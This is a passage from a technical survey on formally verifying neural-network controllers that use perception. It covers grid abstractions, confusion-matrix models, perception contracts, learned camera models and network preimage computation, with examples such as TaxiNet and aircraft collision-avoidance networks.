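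Suppose an engineer wants to prove that the dry-road car is safe from every start between 0.4 and 0.9, using cells of width 1. The model checker returns a run that passes through all four cells and ends in a crash. In the last cell, the real car reaches only positions between 3.4 and 3.9, where it always perceives "near", so the counterexample is spurious. The planner cuts that cell at 3.4. The next counterexample enters the piece from 3 to 3.4, so the planner cuts the previous cell at 2.4, and further rounds add cuts at 1.4 and 0.4. The car's starting cell now leads to the cell from 1.4 to 2, then to 2.4 to 3, and finally to 3.4 to 4, where the car stops. The proof needs only eight cells and doesn't require locating the boundary at 3.3, so the cell from 3 to 3.4 still has both percepts. If the engineer had included a start at 0.1, the real car would have followed the counterexample to a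 crash, and splitting cells could not have removed it.

### When splitting stops helping

Some cells stay undecided because they contain both safe and unsafe starts. In the car example, halving the cells never removes the last such cell, because 0.3 is not a whole multiple of 1/2, 1/4 or any smaller power of 1/2. Other cells contain only safe starts, but the verifier's limits are too loose to show it.

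In *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) treat these two cases differently. They study controllers that turn an image into a continuous action, such as a braking force, so each cell has a range of actions instead of a set of percepts. A learned model replaces the camera, as the next section explains. For each cell, the verifier computes bounds on how well the system can satisfy a property over 20 steps and returns "satisfying", "violating" or "unknown".

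Before verification, Geng and colleagues run 1,000 simulations and fit a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the outcome for starts they haven't simulated. If the model predicts both good and bad outcomes within an unknown cell, the algorithm cuts the cell along the dimension in which the prediction varies most. Otherwise the algorithm assumes that the verifier's limits are too loose. It then tries halving the cell along each dimension in turn, simulates a run from the centre of each half, and adds up the differences between the two runs' actions. It cuts the cell along the dimension with the largest total. They call this action-guided splitting. A wrong prediction wastes time but cannot produce a false certificate, because every verdict still comes from the verifier.

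They tested the method on a braking car and three standard control problems, with 400 seconds of computing time for problems with two varying state variables and 800 seconds for those with four. The table gives the percentage of initial states left unknown.

| Method | MountainCar (2 variables) | Pendulum (2) | CartPole (4) | Braking (4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform splitting, interval bounds | 27.49 | 100 | 100 | 89.11 |
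| Uniform splitting, tighter linear bounds | 0.94 | 22.68 | 27.46 | 87.21 |
| Simulations set the order, all dimensions halved | 1.01 | 20.44 | 21.88 | 80.55 |
| Split where the predicted outcome varies most | 1.01 | 4.29 | 63.36 | 60.96 |
| Action-guided splitting | 1.01 | 4.31 | 8.18 | 55.55 |

In the first row, smaller cells did not help. With plain interval bounds, the verifier had time to check 68,437 cells on Pendulum and 132,689 on CartPole, but it certified nothing on either. Geng and colleagues conclude that a finer partition cannot make up for a loose bounding method.

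The choice of which dimension to split matters most on CartPole, where the controller must keep a pole upright on a moving cart. The cart's speed hardly affects whether the pole stays up, so the rule based on predicted outcomes chose that dimension for only 6 per cent of its splits. But the speed changes where the cart appears in later images, and therefore what the controller does, so action-guided splitting chose it for 34 per cent. On the braking problem, more than half of the initial states were still unknown when time ran out.

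### Controllers that see images

The cell-by-cell approach can also handle some camera images without a learned model of the camera. Estornell, Jung and Everett (2025), in *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations*, use the geometry of the scene to find which images a cell of states can produce. They divide the scene into objects and describe how each one moves in the image as the state changes. In the Acrobot problem, which has two linked arms, the first arm's image rotates with its joint angle, while the second's rotates with its own angle and also shifts with the end of the first arm.

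For each object, their method computes lower and upper limits on every pixel as linear functions of the object's rotation or shift. It combines these into limits on the whole image, accounting for objects that hide parts of others. It then passes the image limits through the controller and the equations of motion to get a box that contains every possible next state. Repeating the procedure from that box bounds the states reachable in two steps, and so on. Bounding the images at 100 by 100 pixels took 4.32 seconds for a pendulum, 17.28 for CartPole and 26.20 for Acrobot.

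### False alarms that build up over time

A planner rounds outwards to whole cells after every move, so small errors can accumulate. In the car examples so far, each step carried cells exactly onto other cells. With cells 0.16 wide, a step of 1 covers 6.25 cells, so every cell lands on parts of two others. The boundary at 3.3 lies in the cell from 3.2 to 3.36, which leaves four cells beyond it where the car certainly stops. Each step back along the road then loses one cell, since only three cells lead entirely into those four, two into those three, and one into those two. The planner certifies 10 of the 25 cells, or 40 per cent of starts, which is a smaller share than with the coarser grid of width 1/4.

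The same thing happens in real applications. Estornell and colleagues compared their boxes with simulated runs and found that the gap grew with the number of steps, especially for Acrobot's second arm. Julian and Kochenderfer could not prove HorizontalCAS safe when the two aircraft had equal speeds, because the errors let the other aircraft get closer in the model than it really could. They also could not prove it safe when they allowed position errors of up to 5 per cent. Many enlarged cells then contained both "strong left" and "strong right", so the model could switch between them until the aircraft collided. A collision in the model does not prove that the real system is unsafe.

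One response is to use regions that fit the movement better than rectangles. Bacci and Parker verified a controller that has to keep a ball bouncing for 20 steps. With rectangles, their upper limit on the probability of failure was 0.63 after 30 minutes of computing. With octagons, it was 0 after 33 minutes. Both runs saved time by merging a new region into an earlier one that contained it. Without merging, rectangles gave a limit of 0.006 but took 91 minutes.

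In a test with two cars, Bacci and Parker also tried shapes with edges chosen to match the network's decision boundary, but these did not bring the same benefit. With merging and the stricter threshold, they gave a limit of 0.47, compared with 0.084 for rectangles and 0.078 for octagons. Bacci and Parker suspect that the new shapes grouped large areas together, which eventually overlapped the unsafe region. Without merging, the three results were close, at 0.038, 0.040 and 0.031. The test shows that errors in movement can matter more than misaligned percepts, although the shapes only approximated the boundary, so it did not test the exact percept partition.

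An alarm can also reveal a real weakness. When Julian and Kochenderfer allowed VerticalCAS pilots a three-second delay, the model reached near collisions because the network kept reversing its advice while the pilot was still following an earlier instruction. A rule against repeated reversals eliminated the near collisions.

### Growth with dimension and the need for a faithful model

A grid with 100 cells per dimension has 10,000 cells in two dimensions and 100 million in four. Splitting only near the percept boundaries reduces this number, but a boundary usually has just one dimension fewer than the space, so covering one in four dimensions at the same resolution still takes on the order of a million cells. Katz and colleagues acknowledge that the cost of their method is exponential in the number of inputs in the worst case and that it will not scale well to images, but they argue that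 practical controllers tend to output the same action over large areas. Another approach is to replace one large model with several smaller ones. *Compositional abstraction and safety synthesis using overlapping symbolic models* (2017) does this, using feedback refinement relations to connect each simplified model to the system.

The number of steps that can be checked is also limited. With a limit of three hours per run, Bacci and Parker could in most cases check at most 20 steps for the ball, 7 for the cars and 6 for a pendulum.

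A grid proof also depends on correct limits for the system's movement. If the real car can take a step of 1.1 and the model allows only 1, the proof is invalid even if it covers every percept. The percept partition has the same weakness and needs a more exact model of the movement. A grid can account for uncertainty by enlarging the set of next states, as Julian and Kochenderfer did with the pilot's acceleration, but this causes more false alarms. For controllers that use images, verification also requires a model of how states produce images. Estornell and colleagues assume a known state, known equations of motion and a scene that divides into objects, which suits simulators, and note that a real system would need further guarantees.

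## The third view: estimate the perception from data

The percept partition and the grid with sets of percepts both need a function from states to percepts. A network that takes coordinates as input provides one, but a network that takes camera images does not, because the image also depends on light, weather and background. For example, when the car photographs the road from position 3.2, the network may return "near" at noon and "far" at dusk, when a shadow covers the end of the road. The position where the label changes depends on the light, so a planner has no fixed boundary to use.

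A planner's state could include the time of day, the weather and everything else that affects the image, but nobody has a formula for how these things produce an image. Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues (2021) argue in *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception* that it therefore makes no sense to prove anything mathematical about the sensor. The networks are also much larger than those in earlier examples. TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing network that helps aircraft follow the centre line of a taxiway, has 24 layers and takes colour images of 360 by 200 pixels, or 216,000 numbers. Even an exact partition of that image space would not show which images a given position produces.

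Supporters of the third view therefore run the network on images from known states, measure its outputs, and build the results into the planner's model.

### Percept frequencies from a confusion matrix

*Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) replaced the camera and TaxiNet with a table of probabilities. TaxiNet estimates the aircraft's distance from the centre line and its heading relative to that line. The researchers divided distance into five classes and heading into three, so that each estimate became a percept. They ran the network on 11,108 images with known positions and counted how often it returned each class for each true class. Dividing each row of this table of counts, called a confusion matrix, by its total gives the probability of each percept. The probabilities for heading were as follows.

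| True heading | Percept "left" | Percept "straight" | Percept "right" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 95.7% | 4.3% | 0% |
| Straight | 30.4% | 67.5% | 2.1% |
| Right | 10.7% | 37.7% | 51.6% |

The researchers combined these probabilities with simple finite models of the controller and the aircraft's movement to form a Markov chain, an MDP without choices. A model checker can then compute the probability that the plane leaves the taxiway, or turns more than 35 degrees from the centre line, within a given number of steps. For example, when the plane is to the right of the line and already heading left, the network has a 4.3 per cent chance of reading its heading as straight. If the network also places the plane on the right, the controller turns the plane further left, which the model counts as an excessive turn.

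The table's size depends on the number of classes, not the size of the network, so the model checker needed less than 0.1 seconds for a typical 30-step query. Building the table does not require the network's weights.

Păsăreanu and colleagues also used the method to assess a run-time check. They used TaxiNet's neuron values to derive rules that indicate a likely error. If an image triggers a rule, the system takes another image, and after ten such failures in a row it aborts. About 82 per cent of the images passed. Accuracy on these was 76.0 per cent for heading and 65.8 per cent for position, compared with 70.0 and 62.4 per cent on all images. The check also lowered the computed probability of an unsafe state.

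### How pooling hides a failure

Each row of a confusion matrix combines the results from every position in a cell, so it can hide a place where the network always fails. Suppose a new network correctly returns "near" everywhere from 3 to 4 except between 3.4 and 3.5, where glare always makes it return "far". An engineer tests it on 10,000 images spread evenly over this cell and finds 1,000 errors. In the resulting model, a car that has just entered the cell has a 10 per cent chance of driving off the road in the next round.

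As with the averaged grid cell earlier, no individual car has that risk, because every car that arrives between 3.4 and 3.5 crashes and every other car stops. If all cars start between 0.4 and 0.5, they all crash. Smaller cells reveal the problem, but each contains fewer of the 10,000 images.

| Cell width | Images per cell | Highest error rate in any cell |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 10% |
| 1/2 | 5,000 | 20% |
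| 1/4 | 2,500 | 40% |
| 1/8 | 1,250 | 80% |
| 1/16 | 625 | 100% |

The choice of cells therefore matters here too, and the engineer does not know in advance how narrow the failing strip is.

TaxiNet's classes have the same problem. The central class for position is 3.2 metres wide, and the network's average error is about 1.2 metres. When the plane is on the centre line, an estimate has to be wrong by more than 1.6 metres to fall into another class, but when the plane is 1.5 metres to the right, an error of 0.2 metres can be enough. The confusion matrix uses the same accuracy, 84.2 per cent, for both positions.

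Pooling different lighting conditions has a similar effect. Watson, Alur and colleagues measured it in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) by sorting the TaxiNet images into bright and dark ones. Heading accuracy was 91.25 per cent on the bright images and 53.87 per cent on the dark. They then computed the highest probability of an unsafe state within 40 steps for a plane that starts centred and straight with probability at least 0.9. It was 0.030 in bright light and 0.551 in the dark. With a single matrix for all images it was 0.307, which is about ten times too high for bright light and far too low for the dark.

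Watson and colleagues acknowledge that dividing a continuous state space into cells can also introduce inaccuracies. They avoid the issue by assuming that the cell and the lighting together determine the percept probabilities. The glare example violates this assumption.

### What confidence intervals repair

A confidence interval accounts for the limited number of images. TaxiNet recognised a straight heading in 4,748 of 7,035 images, and the 95 per cent interval around that rate is about ±1.1 percentage points. For planes on the far left of the taxiway, the network was right in 101 of 398 images, and the interval is about ±4.3 points.

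Intervals are also useful for errors that never occurred in the sample. TaxiNet did not return "right" for any of the 2,101 images of a plane heading left, so the table gives this error a probability of zero. With 95 per cent confidence, however, we can only say that the true probability is below about 0.14 per cent. At that upper limit, the error would have a 76 per cent chance of occurring at least once in 1,000 independent readings.

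Păsăreanu and colleagues used a tool called FACT to turn the intervals for individual percepts into an interval for the safety of the whole system. It could handle only four steps within two hours, and only after they removed the transitions that had never occurred. In a smaller test over three steps, removing these transitions barely changed the result.

Intervals do not solve the pooling problem. In the glare example, 10,000 images give an interval of roughly 9.4 to 10.6 per cent. A million images would narrow it to between 9.94 and 10.06 per cent, and a car at 3.45 would still crash every time. The interval correctly describes the average over the cell, but the car's safety depends on its exact position.

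The calculation also assumes that the images are independent. If the 7,000 images came from 70 recordings, each with 100 almost identical frames, they would contain about as much information as 70 independent images, and the interval should be about 11 points either way instead of 1.1.

### A framework for verification and validation

Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, build a model from confidence intervals and then test whether it still fits in a new environment. They divide the state space into tiles and collect the network's state estimates in each one. For every estimate that occurs in a tile, they compute a Clopper–Pearson interval, which is a cautious confidence interval for its probability. To find the possible next tiles, they apply the controller and the equations of motion at the corners of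 each tile and of each cell of estimates, and include every tile that the resulting range touches. This produces an interval Markov decision process, like the models of Bacci and Parker.

A model checker computes the lowest probability of success that the model allows, which they write as 1 − β. Their first theorem combines this with the confidence level 1 − α of the intervals:

Pr over training data [ Pr over runs (the run succeeds) ≥ 1 − β ] ≥ 1 − α.

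The inner probability concerns the system's behaviour, and the outer one concerns the random sampling of the data. If the researchers repeated the whole procedure many times with new data, the bound would be too high in at most a fraction α of the repetitions.

In one case study, an agent in a square of side 12 has to come within 2 units of a target in fewer than 100 steps without hitting a barrier. It knows its own position, but its estimate of the target's position is noisy. Peper and colleagues used 576 tiles and 200 estimates per tile. With α = 0.05, the guaranteed probability of success was 0.69 from the corner furthest from the target and 0.84 from a point close to it. Almost every run succeeded in simulations of the same environment, so the bound was valid but well below the observed success rate.

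The other case study is the mountain car, which must build up momentum to climb a hill and estimates its position from a noisy image. With 1,008 tiles and 100 images per tile, the guaranteed probability of reaching the goal within 200 steps was 0.9991 from each of two starting states. Both starting states are easy. In one, the car is already at top speed and about four steps from the goal.

The theorem assumes that the model covers the real system with confidence 1 − α, but the published algorithm does not fully ensure this. It divides α among the possible estimates within a tile but not among the tiles. If the intervals in each of 576 tiles hold with 95 per cent confidence, we can expect up to 29 tiles to have a wrong interval. Dividing α among the tiles as well would fix this, but it would widen the intervals and weaken the bounds. The corner test leaves another gap, because a neural controller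 may choose a different action inside a tile than at any of its corners. Katz and colleagues use a verifier in such cases, while Peper and colleagues rely on simulations, in which their model covered all the observed runs.

They also varied the tile size in the target-reaching task. The guaranteed probability of success was 0.036 with tiles of width 1, 0.067 with 0.8, 0.695 with 0.75 and 0.9998 with 0.5. The last figure is hard to reconcile with the bounds of 0.69 to 0.84 that they report elsewhere for the same width and α. Still, the results suggest that the choice of tiles can determine whether the guarantee is useful.

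The validation step uses data from a new environment. For each tile, Peper and colleagues work out which percept probabilities are plausible given the new data, draw many of them at random, and count the share that falls inside the model's intervals. They then take the median share over all tiles. In four tests in the original environment, the median was between 0.65 and 0.78. The median was 0 in ten environments with biased estimates of the target's position, where the agent succeeded in between 2.5 and 50.5 per cent of runs.

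These tests included only large biases, of 2.45 units or more. The researchers excluded smaller ones because they could not establish whether the model still applied. The median is also a weaker condition than their second theorem, on new environments, requires. The median can be 0.7 even when the share is zero in almost half the tiles, and those could be the tiles next to a barrier. Using the lowest share instead would be safer, but they found it too sensitive to tiles with little data.

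### Perception contracts

A perception contract gives a set of permitted outputs for each state, without probabilities. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) describes two conditions that together make the real system safe. First, the contract must contain what the real perception returns, at least in the relevant part of the environment. Second, the system must stay within a chosen safe set whichever permitted output the perception returns.

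Hsieh and colleagues start from the second condition and ask how large an error the controller can tolerate. Suppose the car's network estimates its position as a number, and the car stops if the estimate is 3 or more. When the car is below position 3, no error can cause a crash in the next round, because both actions keep it on the road. At 3.7, the estimate can be up to 0.7 too low and the car will still stop. If the contract has one error limit per cell, that limit has to be safe at the worst position in the cell. It is 0.5 for the cell from 3.5 to 4, but 0 for the cell from 3 to 3.5. Splitting the cell from 3 to 3.5 in half raises the limit to 0.25 in its upper half.

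Their main case study is an electric vehicle that keeps to its lane using LaneNet, a network that estimates the vehicle's distance from the lane's centre and its angle to the lane. For each cell, the researchers collected at least 300 simulated images and used linear regression to find the network's typical output as a function of the true values. This corrects for systematic errors, such as a tendency to place the vehicle too far left. They then computed the largest radius around that output within which no estimate would make the vehicle's tracking error grow.

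This contract is safe by construction, but the network's outputs may not satisfy it. Hsieh and colleagues therefore measured the share of test outputs that fell within the permitted radius. With the finest of three partitions, at 160 cells, this share exceeded 90 per cent in several cells. It was higher when they tested only on two-lane roads than when they also included four-lane and six-lane roads. In a second study, of a robot that drives between rows of crops, smaller cells also raised the share.

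The method failed where the tracking error was close to zero, because almost any wrong estimate there increases the error. Hsieh and colleagues consider this less serious, since a vehicle in such a state is usually centred in its lane, but the contract gives no useful guarantee there. They also warn against reading the measured share as a probability of safety, because the test images may be distributed differently from those on the road. The share is also pooled across positions and lighting conditions, so the outputs that break the contract could all come from one position or one kind of light.

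If the network breaks the contract, the safety proof no longer applies. Watson and colleagues point out that the contract then gives no measure of how unsafe the system is. A confusion matrix at least makes it possible to quantify the risk.

An inverse perception contract takes the network's output and returns a set that contains the true value with high probability. The controller can use this set while the system is running. Sun, Yang and Mitra learned such a contract for a quadcopter's vision system in *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications* (2023). Their controller used it to land the quadcopter safely on a pad, which a controller without it failed to do.

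### Learned models of the camera

Another approach is to train a second network that generates the image the camera would take in a given state. This network is joined to the perception network and the controller to form one large network that turns a state into an action. The combined network has only a few inputs, so a verifier can divide their range into cells and bound the actions in each, as in the second view.

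Geometry can sometimes replace the learned generator, as in the work of Estornell and colleagues, but a street scene is harder to describe geometrically. In 2022, Sydney Katz and colleagues trained a generative adversarial network (GAN) on images from a flight simulator to verify an aircraft taxiing system. A GAN produces different images of the same state by varying a few extra inputs, called latents. These have no direct physical meaning, so it is unclear which lighting or weather conditions a proof over a range of latents covers. The model of Geng and colleagues has no latents and produces only one image per state, so it leaves out the variation that motivated the third view.

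*Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, September 2026) gives the latents a physical meaning. In a model for emergency braking, the latent is the height of the sun, from 0 to 90 degrees. The researchers trained the model on images from simulated drives, each recorded with the car's state and the sun's height. The model has fewer than 29,000 parameters and took about 30 seconds to train.

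They compared generated images with simulated frames not used in training, using a structural similarity measure that gives identical images a score of 1. The colour braking model scored 0.823, while an earlier GAN with more than 130 times as many parameters scored 0.489. On greyscale images of the same task, the scores were 0.713 and 0.449.

In the braking task, a car has to stop before it reaches an obstacle. The starting states cover distances from 0 to 60 metres and speeds from 0 to 30 metres per second, divided into 10,000 cells. The procedure first simulates thousands of runs from each cell. If any run ends in a collision, the procedure marks the cell as falsified. Otherwise it tries to prove the whole cell safe for every permitted image. To do this, it computes forwards from the cell, splitting the cell further where necessary, and backwards from the collision states.

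| Camera model | Procedure | Verified | Falsified | Unresolved | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greyscale GAN | Earlier work by Cai and others | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 | 374 |
| Greyscale GAN | Akinwande and colleagues | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 | 1,043 |
| Colour world model | Akinwande and colleagues | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 | 550 |

Most of the falsified cells reflect the car's braking limit rather than a fault in the perception. At full braking, the car slows by 7.93 metres per second every second, so it needs about 57 metres to stop from 30 metres per second. A collision is unavoidable from about 32 per cent of the starting states, and the procedure falsified about 35 per cent of the cells. The researchers had not yet analysed 1,822 of the 1,825 unresolved cells.

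The colour result applies to a simpler perception network than the one in the original benchmark. In a separate test with 10 GPU-hours for each network, the procedure verified 120 cells with the simpler network and 10 with a network of the original type and size. The larger network was more accurate, with an average distance error of 0.17 metres, compared with 0.38 for the simpler one. Akinwande and colleagues also state that no formal guarantee connects their model to the camera it replaces. They trained and tested the model only on simulated images, and its single latent does not represent rain or fog.

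### Errors that persist and conditions that change

A Markov chain built from a confusion matrix draws each percept independently, given the current cell. Real errors often persist, because low sun or a dirty lens affects many images in a row. Suppose the network is wrong in 10 per cent of images and three errors in a row cause a crash. The probability of a crash in a given set of three consecutive images is 0.1 per cent if errors are independent, but 10 per cent if the cause of an error always lasts for all three.

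The run-time check for TaxiNet depends heavily on this assumption. An image fails the check with probability 0.179, so the probability that ten independent images all fail is about 3 in 100 million. But if dirt on the lens causes the first failure, the next nine images will probably fail too, and the system will abort far more often than the model predicts.

Contracts avoid this problem because they allow any permitted error at every step, including the same one each time. The stochastic world model lets the sun's height take any value in its range at every step, so a proof covers constant light as well as any sequence of changes. Because both methods also cover sequences that never happen, such as a sun that jumps across the sky several times a second, they may fail to prove a safe system safe. The intervals of Peper and colleagues offer less protection. The probabilities may change within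 their intervals from step to step, but a lasting fault can raise the probability of an error to nearly 1, which is outside most of the intervals.

Watson and colleagues model lasting conditions directly by keeping the light constant for blocks of 20 steps, and they derive a bound that holds when the order of the blocks is unknown. Suppose that, from any starting distribution in a certain set, the probability of an unsafe state is at most ε in every type of block, and that the plane's state distribution at the end of the block, given that it stayed safe, is also in the set. The probability of an unsafe state over k blocks is then at most 1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ. For bright blocks alone, they could use ε = 0.01, which gives a bound of 4.9 per cent over five blocks. For any mixture of bright and dark blocks, they needed ε = 0.306, which raises the bound to 84 per cent.

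This method requires an expert to list the relevant conditions and collect images for each. If fog is missing from the list, the bound does not cover it. Păsăreanu and colleagues explicitly assume that the images seen in operation come from the same distribution as the test images. Peper and colleagues' validation step can detect some violations, but only after someone collects data in the new conditions.

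A guarantee with a stated confidence also needs a lot of data when the tolerable risk is small. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a certain error occurs in fewer than one in a million images, an engineer needs about three million independent images without that error for every cell. Hsieh and colleagues argue that analysing the whole system can relax this requirement, because a vehicle moves smoothly and an occasional wrong percept need not endanger it. If a crash requires several errors in a row, each error can be much more common than one in a million. The acceptable error rate then depends on how long errors persist, which a confusion matrix does not record.

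## Can the percept boundaries be computed, and at what cost?

A planner that divides the state space along the percept boundaries must know exactly where they are. With a grid, it only needs to know which percepts occur in each cell, and a model built from measured outputs doesn't need the boundaries. Following the boundaries is therefore practical only if they can be computed for networks of a useful size. For networks with about 20 neurons, computing the exact preimage of a single percept has taken between just under one hour and just under two hours, while a close approximation takes seconds.

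### Working backwards through the network

Yan and colleagues use an exact method that Matoba and Fleuret developed for networks that advise pilots, in *Exact Preimages of Neural Network Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2020). The method starts from a condition on the class scores, such as "'far' scores at least as high as 'near'", and translates it into conditions on the inputs, one layer at a time.

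A linear layer computes z = Wx + a. If the condition on z is Az ≤ b, substituting the formula for z gives AWx ≤ b − Aa, so the preimage of a polyhedron is a single polyhedron. A ReLU layer is linear once the signs of its inputs are fixed, so the method treats each combination of signs separately. Each combination gives one polyhedron, possibly empty, and the preimage is their union.

The small network from the first section has two hidden neurons, h₁ = max(0, x) and h₂ = max(0, −x). Its score for "far" is h₁ + h₂, and its score for "near" is 1. Computing the preimage of "far" takes three steps.

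1. Write the condition on the scores: h₁ + h₂ ≥ 1.
2. Go back through the ReLU layer. Let z₁ and z₂ be the neurons' values before negative numbers become zero. If both are positive, the condition is z₁ + z₂ ≥ 1. If only z₁ is positive, it is z₁ ≥ 1, and if only z₂ is positive, it is z₂ ≥ 1. If neither is positive, it is 0 ≥ 1, which is impossible.
3. Go back through the linear layer by substituting z₁ = x and z₂ = −x. The case with both positive now requires 0 ≥ 1 and drops out. The other two cases give x ≥ 1 and x ≤ −1.

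The network breaks ties in favour of "near", so 1 and −1 are "near", and "far" is x > 1 or x < −1. If the two neurons take separate inputs x and y instead, three of the four cases remain. Each gives a polygon, and the polygons touch, forming one region with two corners in its edge.

Deeper networks require repeating these steps for every polyhedron found so far. Matoba and Fleuret show that the method also covers convolutions, max-pooling and residual connections, because all of these can be rewritten with linear and ReLU operations. *The inverse problem for neural networks* (2023) treats piecewise linear activation functions in general and suggests using conservative piecewise linear approximations for others.

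An exact preimage contains every piece of a percept's region, including small ones that sample points can miss. In a plot of one of Julian and Kochenderfer's networks, Matoba and Fleuret noticed islands of "strong right" inside an area of "weak right". The lookup table the network was trained to imitate has no such islands.

### Why the number of pieces grows

A layer of n neurons has 2ⁿ sign combinations, or 16,384 for the parking network's 14 neurons, but most never occur. With d inputs, n neurons in one layer divide the input space into at most 1 + n + C(n, 2) + … + C(n, d) regions, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k of the n neurons. For 16 neurons, the limit is 137 regions with two inputs and 697 with three. For 256 neurons and eight inputs, it is about 420 trillion. Each further layer can divide these regions again.

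A program also takes time to rule out the sign combinations that never occur. *PREMAP* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports running the exact method on a parking network with 20 hidden neurons and four labels. It took 3,175 seconds per label on average, although the average preimage had only 13 polygons. On VerticalCAS networks with 21 hidden neurons, it took 6,363 seconds and found 131 polyhedra. One extra neuron doubles the number of sign combinations, and the time doubled too, although the two tasks also differ in other ways. If the time kept doubling with each neuron, a network with 30 would take more than five weeks per label.

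Matoba and Fleuret kept their network small for this reason. They plotted the preimages of a 16-neuron network that agreed with the lookup table about 96 per cent of the time. Julian and Kochenderfer's networks had five layers of 25 neurons and agreed with it 97 to 98 per cent of the time.

Checking a grid also takes a lot of computation, because it needs a separate query for each cell and each percept, and a single query can take exponential time in the worst case. Matoba and Fleuret conjecture that computing a whole preimage is about as hard as answering one such query. If they are right, the exact method would take much less computation than checking a fine grid.

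They also estimated how many cells of a regular grid a percept boundary crosses in HorizontalCAS. With 40 cells per dimension, the network gave different advice at different corners in 5.1 per cent of cells. With 200 per dimension, the share fell to 1.0 per cent, but the number of such cells rose from about 3,300 to about 80,000. These figures are lower limits, since a boundary can cross a cell without separating its corners.

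### Approximations from inside and outside

Since 2023, several groups have saved time by computing approximate preimages. An inner approximation contains only inputs that produce the percept, while an outer approximation contains all such inputs and possibly others. Kotha, Brix and colleagues (2023) developed a method for outer approximations in *Provably Bounding Neural Network Preimages*. *Provable Preimage Under-Approximation for Neural Networks (Full Version)* (2023) introduced a method for inner ones that was on average 564 times faster than the exact method on VerticalCAS. *PREMAP* extends that work to compute both.

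These methods bound each ReLU neuron's output between two straight lines. If a neuron's input z can lie anywhere between a negative number l and a positive number u, its output is at most u(z − l)/(u − l) and at least αz, for any α between 0 and 1. Carrying these lines through all the layers gives linear lower and upper bounds on the difference between two class scores. The first class has the higher score wherever the lower bound is positive, and the lower score wherever the upper bound is negative.

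For the two-neuron network on the interval from −2 to 2, the upper lines for the two neurons are x/2 + 1 and −x/2 + 1, which add up to an upper bound of 2 on the score of "far". This bound is above 1, the score of "near", everywhere, so the outer approximation of "far" is the whole interval. For the lower bound, choosing α = 1 for the first neuron and α = 0 for the second gives a score of at least x. The inner approximation is then everything above 1, which is half of the true preimage. No choice of α finds both halves, because a single linear bound cannot describe two separate pieces.

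Splitting the interval at 0 solves the problem. On each side, one neuron is always active and the other always inactive, so the lines match the neurons exactly, and both approximations equal the true preimage. Larger networks need many splits. Zhang and colleagues always split the part where the approximation and the true preimage differ most in volume. They estimate these volumes from random samples, which they use only to guide the search and measure its progress. Their method proves that every point in an inner approximation has the right label, and the result remains valid if the program stops early.

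The program can split either an input's range or a neuron's two cases. *Closing the Loop* describes both kinds of split for verifying neural controllers. When there are few inputs, splitting an input's range often works better because it can settle several neurons at once. For a controller that balances a pole on a cart, Zhang and colleagues needed 3 polyhedra with input splits and 106 with neuron splits.

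The table gives averages over the four labels of the parking network and over nine VerticalCAS networks. A share above 100 per cent means the approximation extends beyond the true preimage.

| Task | Method | Polyhedra | Share of true preimage | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parking, 20 neurons | Exact | 13 | 100% | 3,175 |
| | Inner | 4 | 94.5% | 1.1 |
| | Outer | 4 | 108.1% | 1.1 |
| VerticalCAS, 21 neurons | Exact | 131 | 100% | 6,363 |
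| | Inner | 15 | 90.8% | 10.8 |
| | Outer | 1 | 104.1% | 1.0 |

### Planning with an uncertain strip

The planner cannot determine the percept for a state that lies between the inner and outer approximations. Assigning a single percept there anyway repeats the midpoint grid's mistake. To stay sound, the planner has to allow every percept whose outer approximation contains the state.

Suppose the approximations for the car show that the network returns "far" below 3.28 and "near" from 3.31 onwards. In the strip between these points, the planner's model must allow for the car either stopping or driving on. The planner can then certify 69 per cent of starting positions as safe and 28 per cent as fatal, leaving 3 per cent undecided. The regular grid needs cells of width 1/32 to do about as well. If the planner had labelled the whole strip "near", it would have declared a car starting at 0.29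 safe, although that car reaches 3.29, still perceives "far" and crashes.

A lower bound on value needs a similar change. For each state in the strip, the planner takes the plan's lowest value after any permitted percept. The earlier plan is worth −240 under a belief spread evenly from 2 to 3, but its lower bound becomes −248 because the planner has to count positions up to 3.31 as "far".

The strip causes less trouble for beliefs made of individual points, since the planner can run the network at each point and get the exact percept. Yan and colleagues' algorithm computes its upper bound for such beliefs from the points alone, so the strip would loosen only the lower bound. If a point in the strip keeps the two bounds apart, the planner can refine the approximation there. With beliefs spread over regions, an agent that perceives "near" has to keep the positions in the strip without knowing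 which are really "near", so it can no longer calculate its belief exactly.

Yan and colleagues list approximate preimages as future work. They also note that the exact method can be applied to a simplified version of a network. A proof would hold for the simplified network, and would cover the original only if the difference between the two networks' percepts were bounded.

### Movement that bends the regions

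Exact percept boundaries are not enough, because the vehicle's movement must also keep the regions polyhedral.

VerticalCAS meets this condition. In Yan and colleagues' model, the other aircraft climbs at a constant 30 feet per second. If the pilot's aircraft is climbing at c feet per second and accelerates upwards at 3 feet per second squared, a relative altitude of h feet becomes h − c + 28.5 feet one second later. The states that end up at or below 100 feet are therefore those with h − c ≤ 71.5, and the edge of this set is a tilted plane. The motion also preserves volume, so a belief spread evenly over a region stays even.

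HorizontalCAS also has flat percept boundaries. Its inputs are the two coordinates of the other aircraft and the angle between the two flight paths, and Matoba and Fleuret's plot for one fixed angle consists of polygons. But when the aircraft move, the change in the coordinates depends on the angle, so pulling a flat boundary back through this movement gives a curved surface, as with the earlier vehicle that moves along its heading. Pulling the surface back again curves it further. Fixing the angle does not avoid this, since both aircraft may turn during the encounter.

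Yan and colleagues' finite representation fails when the percept boundaries are curved, however small the network is. A planner could enclose each curved boundary between two polyhedra and allow both outcomes in between. This would give a sound but inexact model, much like the grid on which Julian and Kochenderfer proved HorizontalCAS safe for fixed turn rates.

### How long the planner took

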